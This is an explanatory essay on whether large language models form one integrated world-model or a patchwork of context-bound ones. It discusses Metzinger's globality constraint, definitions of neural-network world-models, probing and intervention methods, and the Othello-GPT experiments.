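# Do language models have one coherent world-model or a patchwork of context-bound models?

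## What does the globality constraint require?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's globality constraint requires that whatever a person is conscious of be available to many of that person's capacities at once and belong to a single, integrated model of the world. He set it out in *Being No One* (2003), which treats consciousness as a matter of how a system represents things and offers ten constraints on conscious representations. Kant and William James wrote about the underlying topic, the unity of consciousness, long before him.

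The constraint also helps to frame a question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In learning to predict text, these programs may form a world-model, meaning an internal representation that the system uses and whose structure matches some part of the world. If they do, it could be a single model or a patchwork of partial models and rules of thumb that nothing reliably keeps consistent. Metzinger's constraint describes one specific way of having a single model. Whether a language model is organised in that way is a narrower question than whether it is conscious, because Metzinger requires more than globality for consciousness.

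In *Précis*, a summary of the book, Metzinger (2005) combines three constraints to get the simplest consciousness he can conceive of, which he describes as the presence of a world. Globality supplies a coherent model of reality, presentationality makes everything in the model appear as happening now, and transparency prevents the system from recognising the model as a model. On his account, a system could therefore satisfy globality without being conscious.

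### Available to many processes

When a woman sees a cup on her kitchen table, she can attend to the chip in its rim, say the word "cup", remember where she bought it, decide that it needs washing, and reach for the handle, without having to look again for each of these. Her brain also measures her blood pressure and acts on it all day, but she cannot report the reading or plan around it. Information about the cup is globally available, unlike information about her blood pressure. Metzinger, whose own example is a perceived colour, lists availability for attention, thought, autobiographical memory, speech and the control of action.

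Not every conscious content is available in all of these ways. According to Metzinger's popular book *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), as quoted in the blog post *Let's Read* (2020), people can discriminate more than 150 wavelengths between 430 and 650 nanometres but can accurately re-identify fewer than 15 colours. So a person can attend to an exact shade of green without being able to form a lasting concept of it. Metzinger therefore requires only availability for attention and for motor control, and he concludes that a creature without concepts or language can still be conscious. This minimum is hard to apply to language models because they have language but, unless someone connects them to a robot, no movements to control. Anyone who applies the constraint to them has to decide what stands in for action, and the obvious candidate is the choice of the next word.

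Some evidence also suggests that information can be unevenly available even among the capacities a person has. *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (Marcel 1994) describes an experiment in which ten people judged whether a barely visible light had come on during a one-second interval. On each trial they answered with a wink, a button press and speech. When Marcel asked them to report only what they were aware of, their winks in the first blocks signalled a light on 65 percent of the trials that had one and 37.5 percent of the trials that did not. For speech the figures were 55 and 42.5 percent. On some trials a person pressed the button for "yes" while saying "no", and did not notice the contradiction. When Marcel told people to guess, their accuracy rose and the three kinds of answer hardly differed.

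Marcel concludes that a person's awareness of their own experience can split, so that the "reporter" behind the finger has access to something that the "reporter" behind the voice lacks. He acknowledges that this is speculative. His evidence also comes from hurried answers about lights at the threshold of vision, and people who could take their time did notice when they contradicted themselves, so the finding may not extend to something like a cup in plain view. Still, it is a reason not to read "globally available" as "equally available to everything".

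### Part of one world

The other part of the constraint is that each conscious content has a place in one overall situation. The woman sees the cup on the table, the table in the kitchen, and the kitchen as the place where she is now.

Metzinger treats the two parts, embedding in a world-model and global availability, as nearly one. He writes in the summary that to say contents are globally available means that they "can always be found in a world". A table in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience* (Metzinger, 2004) lists availability to attention, will and thought as the causal role of embedding in a world-model. So he takes embedding and availability to be the same phenomenon described at two levels.

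That may be right about people, but global availability and coherence can occur separately in principle. Suppose every department in an office reads the same noticeboard, where one notice puts a meeting at two o'clock and another puts it at three. Everyone has access to both notices, but the office has no consistent schedule. A clerk in the same office could keep a perfectly consistent calendar in a locked drawer, where nobody else can use it. Global workspace theory, from which Metzinger takes the notion of global availability, is mostly about access rather than consistency. For an artificial system, evidence of wide availability is therefore not yet evidence of a single world-model, and a consistent internal map may serve only one narrow task.

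What sort of model does Metzinger have in mind? He picks out three features of it.

The globality constraint requires the model to depict numerically one reality. Things are numerically identical when they are one and the same thing, so two matching cups from the same factory are not numerically identical. When a woman sees a cup and hears a kettle, her model places both in the same world. A system with two excellent models of a kitchen would not meet this requirement, however well the models agreed, if nothing established that both were models of the same kitchen.

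The model is also coherent. Metzinger doesn't formally define coherence here, but his sense is closer to the parts of the model being connected than to logical consistency, which even a set of unrelated statements can have. At the level of the brain, he connects coherence with how strongly the events that carry the model correlate with each other.

Finally, the model constantly integrates its contents, which produces the coherence. When one content changes, the others that depend on it are adjusted. If someone moves the cup to a shelf, the woman expects the table to be clear, reaches upwards when she wants coffee, and stops worrying about her elbow, all without first working through a list of consequences. Metzinger argues that because everything in the model affects everything else, the system can in principle update the whole in a single step. This is the most demanding of the three features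 and probably the easiest to test from outside, by changing one thing and checking whether the things that depend on it also change.

The parts must be integrated without merging. If they all merged, the system could no longer represent the cup, the table and the kitchen, or the differences between them. Metzinger mentions epilepsy and deep sleep, in which large populations of neurons fire in uniform synchrony and consciousness is typically absent. He wants a nested arrangement in which features belong to objects, objects belong to scenes, and all scenes belong to one world.

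The constraint applies only to conscious information, which Metzinger defines as a subset of the information currently active in the system. He expects a brain to contain many integrated processes at once, typically with one larger than the rest, and he thinks this largest process underlies the conscious model. He takes this picture from the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, whose "dynamic core" is a shifting cluster of neurons that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. From it he predicts that the information processing of any system with a conscious model of reality, biological or not, will contain a single area of maximal causal density. So a system could contain many stray and conflicting representations and still meet the constraint, provided that they stay outside the one integrated model.

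### What a single model is for, and when people have one

Metzinger thinks a single world-model helps a system deal with ambiguity and with too much information. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube, can be read in depth in two ways, but a viewer sees only one at a time. Because the model contains only one reading at a time, attention and action have something definite to work on. These processes also have less data to handle, because they operate on the finished scene and can ignore the many signals that went into it. He also thinks a single model makes the system more flexible, because once information is in the model, many specialised processes can use it directly, in whatever combination the circumstances require.

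In the summary, Metzinger says that conscious states are part of an integrated world-model "in standard situations", and he names akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients lie awake but hardly move or speak, as a possible exception. A note under the 2004 table restricts the whole list of constraints to human beings in non-pathological waking states. Applying the constraint to a language model therefore takes it outside the range for which he first stated it, although he allows in the same article that researchers might choose "certain artificial systems" as the class to study.

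*The Ego Tunnel*, in passages that *Let's Read* reproduces, describes patients who cannot integrate sight and hearing. One of them saw a man's mouth move and noticed that the movement did not belong to what he heard. Other patients speak of "shattered worlds". Metzinger comments that some kind of world must remain for them to experience it as shattered, and that they would go blank if the scene dissolved completely. He offers no measurement to support this claim about how much unity consciousness needs, but it shows that he thinks a person can lose integration in part.

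Dreams do meet the constraint. A dreamer also operates under one world-model, described in the summary as "more or less coherent", even though the brain works very differently than it does in waking life. The model therefore need not be true of the dreamer's surroundings, since someone asleep in bed can dream of being on a train, and it need not depend on current sensory input. So pointing out that a language model has no eyes, or that some of what it represents is false, is not enough to show that it fails the globality constraint.

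### At one moment, or from one occasion to the next?

"One integrated world-model" can mean two things. On a momentary reading, all of the system's conscious contents at any given time belong to a single model. On a persistent reading, that model is the same on every occasion, so Tuesday's model is Monday's with revisions. A system could satisfy only the momentary reading if it built a new, well-integrated model each time and discarded it afterwards.

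The text supports the momentary reading. Metzinger writes that globality consists in being embedded in a model of the world "at any point in time". His description of a being that satisfies only globality, presentationality and transparency is stronger evidence. It would live in one frozen instant, with no experience of duration or change, a condition he calls "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness". He suspects that no such being exists, but the thought experiment settles the interpretation, because a being that lives in a single instant cannot carry a model from one occasion to another and so could not satisfy globality if globality required persistence.

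Later in the summary, Metzinger uses a phrase that suggests persistence, "temporally stable model of reality", when explaining perspectivalness, the constraint that experience is centred on a self. He denies that perspectivalness is necessary for consciousness, and he thinks certain religious experiences and severe states of depersonalisation are conscious without it. Change over time falls under a separate constraint, dynamicity, which he adds after the minimal three.

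Bayne (2010) draws the same distinction in *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of a book on the unity of consciousness. He separates unity at a time from unity across time and confines his main thesis to experiences that a subject has simultaneously. The globality constraint does not require unity across time either, so the persistent reading goes beyond it. Whether a machine meets that reading is still a good question, if only because people who rely on a system would like today's answer to agree with yesterday's.

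### Does consciousness need a coherent model at all?

Bayne also raises a serious objection. He calls conscious states representationally unified to the degree that their contents are integrated with each other, and he denies that consciousness must be unified in this way. He is arguing against the psychologist Bernard Baars, who held that conscious experience is limited to one internally consistent content at any moment, and the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who tied unity partly to a unified conception of the world. Bayne does not discuss Metzinger here, but embedding in a single coherent model is a kind of representational unity, so the objection applies to Metzinger too.

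Bayne argues against consistency with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines judges them equal but still sees them as unequal. The judgement and the look conflict, yet both are conscious. He argues against integration more generally by citing disorders such as integrative agnosia, whose sufferers no longer experience objects as coherent wholes but are still conscious. He concludes that representational unity might be an ideal that consciousness tends towards, but that not every conscious subject must have it. He thinks people never lose a more basic unity, in which a subject's experiences at any one time all occur together, as parts of one total state. This thesis does not require the contents to fit together well. It also helps little in deciding how a language model is organised,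 because we would first have to know that the model has experiences.

The illusion is a weaker objection to Metzinger's view than to Baars's. The woman who has measured the lines takes her visual impression and her judgement to be about the same two lines on the same page. She can notice that the impression and the judgement conflict, and treat the impression as just how the lines look. Metzinger explicitly says that a world-model makes the distinction between appearance and reality available, so one model can contain both contents if it represents the conflict between them. The objection would be stronger if the two contents guided her behaviour separately and nothing registered the conflict, as seems to happen for a fraction of a second to the people in Marcel's experiment.

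Agnosia is harder to accommodate. Metzinger can appeal to "standard situations", which saves the constraint from refutation but turns a requirement on consciousness into a description of how healthy people usually are. A better reply is to give up the idea that a system either has an integrated model or has none. Wiese (2017), who wrote his dissertation under Metzinger, does something similar in *Experienced Wholeness*. He uses "globality" for the related claim that everything a person experiences is unified in experience, and he argues for relaxing it. On his view, people experience many wholes at once, some nested inside others, and some wholes are stronger than others. A group of cups on a shelf, for example, is a weaker whole than each cup. Wiese credits a passage in *Being No One* as an important precursor, so the amendment is at least in the spirit of the original.

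If wholeness is a matter of degree, a patient with agnosia has a less integrated world and is not a counterexample to the theory. There is then no sharp line between a single model with some loosely connected parts and a patchwork with some good connections, but that seems acceptable. Anyone judging a particular system therefore has to specify which contents are integrated with which, and how reliably. Inconsistency in what people believe, as opposed to what they perceive, raises separate difficulties.

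### How a language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about that design determine where in them one could look for a world-model.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer transforms the vectors using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and ordinarily fixed while people use the model.

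Each layer updates the vector at every token position in two steps. Attention gathers information from that position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of overwriting it. If *h* is the vector at some position, attention computes an update *a* and the vector becomes *h* + *a*. The feed-forward network then computes an update *f* from *h* + *a*, and the vector becomes *h* + *a* + *f*. This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program selects a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

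A forward pass is one trip through all the layers. The model's context is the text it can use during that pass, including the user's words and whatever the model has written so far. Given "Mia put the cup in the sink. The cup is now in the", attention at the last position can bring in information from the position of "sink", so the model can predict that word again. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so "sink" cannot change the vector at the first "cup".

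Models that work this way have both stored knowledge and active content, and much of the evidence depends on the difference. Stored knowledge is what a model's fixed weights allow it to produce, whether or not the model is using it. Active content is what the model represents in its activations, the vectors it computes while processing a particular text. A model may be able to complete "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar". It keeps that ability while it processes a recipe for onion soup, but there is no reason to expect its activations to represent anything about Mongolia then. Similarly, the woman in the kitchen knows her sister's birthday all morning without once being conscious of it.

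Metzinger's constraint applies to active content, since he takes conscious information to be drawn from what is currently active. Suppose a model gives a treaty one date in one conversation and a different date in another. Both conversations use the same weights but ordinarily share no activations. The disagreement is therefore evidence about stored knowledge and counts against a persistent world-model, but it does not by itself show a failure on the momentary reading. To fail on that reading, the model would need to have incompatible contents active during the same text, with nothing to reconcile them or mark the conflict. Disorderly stored knowledge presumably makes this more likely, so it matters even on the momentary reading.

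What counts as a moment for a language model is less obvious. Strictly, it is one forward pass. But attention gives each pass access to information computed at earlier positions, so it is more natural to take the activations over the whole context together and ask whether they form one integrated world-model while the language model processes that text. The analogy with people is loose here, because Metzinger says in *The Ego Tunnel* that people can hardly experience a musical motif or a complex thought as a single whole if it lasts longer than three seconds, whereas a language model's context can hold an entire novel.

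## How could one tell a single world-model from a patchwork?

Counting world-models requires a way to recognise them, and researchers use the term in very different senses. Some apply it to any internal map, others only to something that can simulate what would happen under different circumstances. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, partly because they had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people disagreed about. Their definition applies to neural networks in general, and they illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner.

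### The robot and the floor plan

The robot cleans a living room. The world, *W*, is the room, including the robot's position in it. A camera captures an image, *X*, of the room. The robot's network turns the image into motor commands, *Y*. The network's activations partway through that computation are its internal state, *Z*.

A floor plan of the room, with a dot for the robot, can serve as the candidate world-model, *M*. It leaves out nearly everything about the room. Someone standing in the room can place the dot by looking at the robot. An engineer who has never seen the room can try to calculate the dot's position from the network's activations. If the two dots coincide wherever the robot is, the internal state contains a world-model. In symbols, the requirement is that φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the room, where α is observation, *f* is the computation from image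 to internal state, *g* is the engineer's calculation and φ is the direct marking of the plan. Real networks meet this requirement only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow.

Both φ and *g* must be simple. An engineer free to use any function might extract a floor plan from activations that merely copy the image. The usual choice for *g* is a linear function, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues suggest accepting any description a person can understand, though they concede that this is vague.

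The definition concerns what happens inside a network, so good performance alone doesn't satisfy it. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but it would be odd to say that the table models the game. The model inside the network can be simple, though. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has ranked possible models by the questions they can answer, and Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains his ranking with the solar system. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers, followed by a map, an orrery (a clockwork model whose planets move), and a simulator that could work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. Li and colleagues require only a map, so the robot could have a world-model in their sense and be unable to predict anything about a rearranged sofa.

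### Learned, emergent and causal

Even with simple functions, some uninteresting cases get through, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

Suppose the camera hangs from the ceiling and stamps the robot's coordinates in a corner of every image. The engineer can then read the position from the activations, but she could have read it just as easily from the image. A *learned* world-model is one that no comparably simple function can extract from the input. Simple counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before anyone calls the maps of places found inside language models learned. They also cite a theorem by Floris Takens that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings from a single sensor are enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with *n* dimensions.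 A network trained on such readings might appear to have discovered the hidden system when the reconstruction was already in its data.

The same problem can arise at the output. If the network's job were to print the robot's position, nobody should be surprised to find the position in its activations. An *emergent* world-model is therefore one that no simple function can extract from the output. (Elsewhere "emergent" often means that an ability appears suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

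A network might also contain a world-model without using it. For example, half of a robot's activations could hold a perfect floor plan while the other half drove the motors without consulting it. In a *causal* world-model, the state of the model predicts some aspect of what the network does, even after someone changes that state. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed the neuron at one, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at zero, it wrote unfavourable ones. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so it explains only one aspect of the output. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a world-model inside ChatGPT that determines everything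 it writes.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers feed a network many inputs for which they know the right answer, record its activations, and train a simple function, called a probe, to predict the answer from those activations. They then test the probe on new inputs.

A successful probe can mislead in several ways. A probe that is itself a small neural network may compute the answer from traces of the input, even if the model doesn't represent it. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this worry left her unimpressed by the first results on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game, until other researchers got the same results with linear probes. A probe may also track the wrong property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that another team had trained to detect whether a language model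 represents a sentence as true. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected a property that matched truth only in the original sentences.

A probe that finds the right property shows only that the information is present in the model. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

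To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene on its activations. The simplest intervention is to switch some of them off and see what gets worse. Activation patching is more precise. For example, a researcher saves a model's activations on "The capital of France is", then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to choose the capital. For world-models, the most informative intervention is to edit the content that a probe reads. If the engineer moves the dot to the far wall, the robot should turn as if it were there. That would be much stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which almost any damage can cause.

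### Why several maps can pass

The last definition in the paper is for networks that do many things. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting represented the setting's resulting state. They had no evidence that these representations explained anything when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues call a world-model that operates only for some states of the world a local world-model. They speculate that this is "the most we can hope to find" in general-purpose systems, but offer no detailed argument beyond observing that such systems are often trained on many tasks.

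Suppose the robot also cleans the kitchen, and its charging dock stands in the doorway between the two rooms. Its network has one floor plan for the living room and another for the kitchen, each in its own set of activations. Each plan matches its room, neither can be read off the camera image or the motor commands, and editing either one changes how the robot drives in that room. So both are learned, emergent, causal world-models. But if the robot is in the living room when it sees someone carry the dock away, its kitchen plan may still show the dock in the doorway. The definition allows this because the kitchen plan has to be right only when the robot is in the kitchen.

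Requiring a world-model to cover every state of the house would not solve the problem. If one linear function reads plan A from the activations and another reads plan B, then a single linear function reads both plans side by side. The definition would count the pair as one world-model even if nothing in the network connected them. The definition can be used to establish that a network has the right kind of structure, but not to count how many world-models it has.

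*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two senses in which a network can have a world-model. The weak sense requires only that researchers can work out from the network's activations what is happening in the world. The strong sense also requires the pieces to fit together into a single model, and the network must rely on that model, including in situations it has not met before.

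### Three tests

Metzinger picks out three features of conscious representation: a single reality, coherence and constant integration. Each suggests a test for whether a language model has a single world-model, though the tests are this report's own and not Metzinger's.

If a system depicts one reality, it should represent the same thing in the same way across tasks. A probe that reads the dock's position while the robot is steering should also work while it is planning when to recharge, and an intervention that changes the dock's represented position for one task should change it for the other. A shared format is a sign that both representations are of the same dock, which is what Metzinger requires. But a network could also meet that requirement by using two formats and translating reliably between them. If the probe or intervention fails to carry over, that is a reason to look for such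 a translation before concluding that the network has two unconnected models.

In an integrated world-model, a change to one part should spread to whatever depends on it. Researchers can test this by telling a language model something new or editing its activations, then checking whether the change carries over to consequences that nobody has mentioned. They should also check that unrelated things stay the same, because otherwise a network in which every edit disturbed everything would pass the test.

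A coherent system should reconcile representations that conflict. It can drop one, or keep both and represent the conflict, as people do when they recognize an illusion. It fails if it uses one for one answer and the other for the next without registering the conflict.

The nearest precedent is Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for deciding whether a representation in a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity resembles sameness across tasks, since it requires one decoding method to work for cities, numbers and people alike. They report weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein add that uniformity is relative to the decoding methods available, so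 better methods might find order in what now looks piecemeal. Their coherence standard covers logical consistency and rephrasing, but they leave open how a model's beliefs should change as it reads something new, which is mostly what integration is about.

One must also choose whether to test the language model alone or the whole program built around it. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, such a program can keep an explicit map or a file of notes for the model to consult. Such a file might keep a network consistent when it would otherwise contradict itself, so the whole system could pass a test that the network alone would fail.

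### One closed bridge, four hypotheses

Suppose someone tells a language model that the only road bridge in her town closed this morning. She then asks how to drive to work on the other bank, whether an ambulance from the hospital on that side can still reach her mother quickly, and how business will be at the café beside the bridge. At least four kinds of internal organisation could produce the model's answers.

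The model might have *one integrated model* of the world, in which case it would use a single representation of the town for all three questions. Once the bridge is closed in that representation, the drive gets longer, the ambulance is delayed, and the café loses its passing trade. If she starts a new conversation tomorrow, the model won't remember the closure, but when she describes it again in other words, the model will reason about the same town with the same layout.

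Alternatively, it might build *a fresh integrated model for each context*. Its answers today would be just as good, but tomorrow it might put the café on the opposite bank and give three answers that all fit that location. No single conversation can distinguish this hypothesis from the previous one.

The language model might have *local models joined by a shared format*. Separate models of routes, emergency services, and shops and their customers would each write results to the residual stream in a form the others can use. Information about the closure could then reach all of them, but it might not. The language model might route the ambulance around the closure but then predict that the café will be packed with commuters at eight. Asking about traffic in between might be enough to prevent the mistake. This arrangement would be in effect a single model with parts, which Metzinger's nested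 arrangement allows, if the connections were very reliable, and a patchwork if they often failed.

Or the model might have *only rules of thumb*. One rule makes "detour" and "delays" more likely after "bridge" and "closed", another links ambulances with urgency, and nothing in the activations represents the state of the bridge. The model may still answer correctly, because people have written a great deal about closed roads, but it should make mistakes about consequences that people rarely write about, such as whether the street leading to the bridge is now a good place to teach a child to cycle. However, a large network can store a huge number of rules, so good answers, even to odd questions, are only weak evidence against this hypothesis. Intervening on the activations would be more informative, because if there are only separate rules, researchers should not be able to find one edit that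 makes the model answer all three questions as if the bridge were open.

A model could be organised differently for different subjects. It might build a good map of a town from a description but do arithmetic by rules of thumb.

### Who holds which view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closest to the hypothesis of one integrated model. In remarks that Mitchell quotes, he argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of it. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* attributes a similar view to Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah. Neither account reports any of them claiming that the representation is consistent throughout, so their view may be weaker than the hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses findings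 about internal mechanisms to argue against the view that language models rely only on shallow heuristics. That would count against the hypothesis that models have only rules of thumb, but it wouldn't favour any of the other three hypotheses.

*From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models, given enough suitable training, can keep a coherent state over long interactions in text-based environments. But the models were trained to predict the environment's next state. Because that task so directly requires a world-model, the one they learn may not be emergent in Li and colleagues' sense.

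*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the case for a fresh model in each context. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author of one of three types. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 such articles, trained a small network on them without author labels, and used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A linear probe applied after five propositions identified the author type of unseen articles with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of its output was consistent with that type's beliefs.

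The network in Andreas's experiment had no consistent view of its toy world as a whole, but within an article it usually kept to one author's view. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a language model as a whole to believe anything, because only the particular agents it models in a context have beliefs. He concedes that real models infer such agents much less cleanly. His experiment also shows that a model can be incoherent even within one context, since a network that imitates a self-contradicting author well will contradict itself. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent account, in which initial training teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If that is right, a chatbot's contexts may resemble one another more than the encyclopedia's articles did, because the same character appears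 in most of them.

Levinstein holds a view close to local models with a shared format, though nobody mentioned so far defends exactly that. He told Communications of the ACM, for *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, that the internal models "aren't master world models" but hypotheses about how some components of the world work, and that they operate alongside shallower heuristics. The architecture makes a shared format plausible. Millière and Buckner compare the residual stream to addressable computer memory, where different attention heads read and write in different, possibly separate, regions.

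*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds a mathematical reason why a model might use separate regions. If a world has ten parts and a belief about each takes three numbers to describe, representing all their combinations needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 dimensions. Giving each part its own region takes only two dimensions per part, or 20 in total, because the three numbers are probabilities that add up to one and the third follows from the other two. This smaller representation loses no information as long as the beliefs about the parts are independent. But the bridge and the café's takings are not independent, and if the model is unsure whether the bridge is closed, separate beliefs about each will omit the link between them. A shared format can therefore leave out the dependencies that integration requires.

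*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the worry behind the word "patchwork". It contrasts unified representations, in which a network has one unbroken function for each key capability, with fractured ones, in which it applies a principle only in narrow and arbitrary areas. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that most current learning algorithms are likely to produce the fractured kind, because unified solutions are rare among all those that solve a given problem. The visual comparison in the 2025 paper used networks that each output a single picture, so extending it to language models is still conjecture.

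Others deny that language models have world-models, or at least any worth the name. Yann LeCun argues that systems which generate text one token at a time lack them in principle. Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from memorised text. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that they more likely learn "bags of heuristics" for predicting tokens. Mitchell, writing more cautiously in early 2025, found some evidence for world-models in networks trained on narrow domains, but no strong evidence for abstract ones in language models. She suspects that people also mix models with heuristics, and that our limited memory and energy force us to form general models, whereas a large network can store more rules.

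Part of this disagreement is about what "world-model" means. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus objects that language models try to do without the explicit models of classical software, such as a video game's record of where each character is. He defines a world-model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of entities (quoted in Worden 2026, *AI and World Models*). Worden regards a stable representation of the common ground shared with a user as part of a world-model, and argues that language models lack one. A language model that built an excellent model of the town in each conversation and then discarded it would not meet Marcus's definition, although it could satisfy the momentary reading of the globality constraint.

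## What do models trained on board games represent?

Board games suit this kind of test because their worlds are small and fully known. A short program can work out what is on every square of an Othello board after any sequence of moves, so researchers can check what a probe reads from a network against the correct board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a move can change who holds squares some distance away, a list of moves alone doesn't show which player holds each square.

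### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill, but the researchers did not tell the network that the tokens stood for places or that B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

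The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memory of whole games cannot explain the random-game version's low error rate, because the rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games.

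They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer. These probes might compute the board themselves, though, instead of reading it from the activations. The untrained network is a partial check on that, because its activations also carry traces of the moves, and the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25 percent of squares there. But training might have put the moves into a form that makes the board easier for a probe to compute.

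### Flipping one disc

An intervention gives better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one chosen disc as the opposite colour, then ran the rest of the network to get its prediction. A single edit was not enough, and they had to repeat it at successive layers for the change to persist. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably from unedited information about the moves.

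A four-by-four board is enough to show what the network should do next. Black has just opened at B1 and captured the disc on B2, and it is White's turn. The intervention turns B2 white again.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | black | | |
| **2** | | black → white | black | |
| **3** | | black | white | |
| **4** | | | | |

Before the edit, White can play A1, C1 or A3, each of which traps a black disc against the white one on C3. The edit turns the disc on B2 white, so A1 becomes illegal. D2 and B4 become legal, because they trap the black discs on C2 and B3 against B2. C1 and A3 stay legal. If the network relies on its internal board, its predicted legal moves should change to match. If its predictions did not change, it would be wrong about A1, D2 and B4. The network could not have memorized the answer, because Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc,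 so no game reaches the edited position.

Li and colleagues made 2,000 edits on the full board, half of them to positions that no legal game can produce. They scored the network's predictions against the edited board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the possible positions and 2.59 for the impossible ones. The intervention cut these figures to 0.12 and 0.06. Othello-GPT therefore has a causal world-model, meaning one that it uses to predict moves. It also passes a small test of integration, since changing one disc changes the predictions for moves that depend on it and few others.

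### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed to recover the board that Othello-GPT reliably used. The probes were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, but the network represents whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right 99.6 percent of the time at the best layer, while probes for black and white reached 75 percent.

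A little algebra shows why the earlier probes needed a hidden layer. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *p* = 1. A linear probe that reads *m* and *p* can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bp* + *c*, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white discs. For black discs, *m* and *p* are both 1 or both −1, and the sums for these two cases add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. For white discs, *m* and *p* differ, and the sums for the two cases also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No choice of weights meets both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

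The new labels also made interventions simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she and some collaborators tried to disprove these results and failed.

The network had to learn who owns each disc. Telling which squares are empty takes only a linear function of the moves, because each move names the square it fills and a filled square never becomes empty again.

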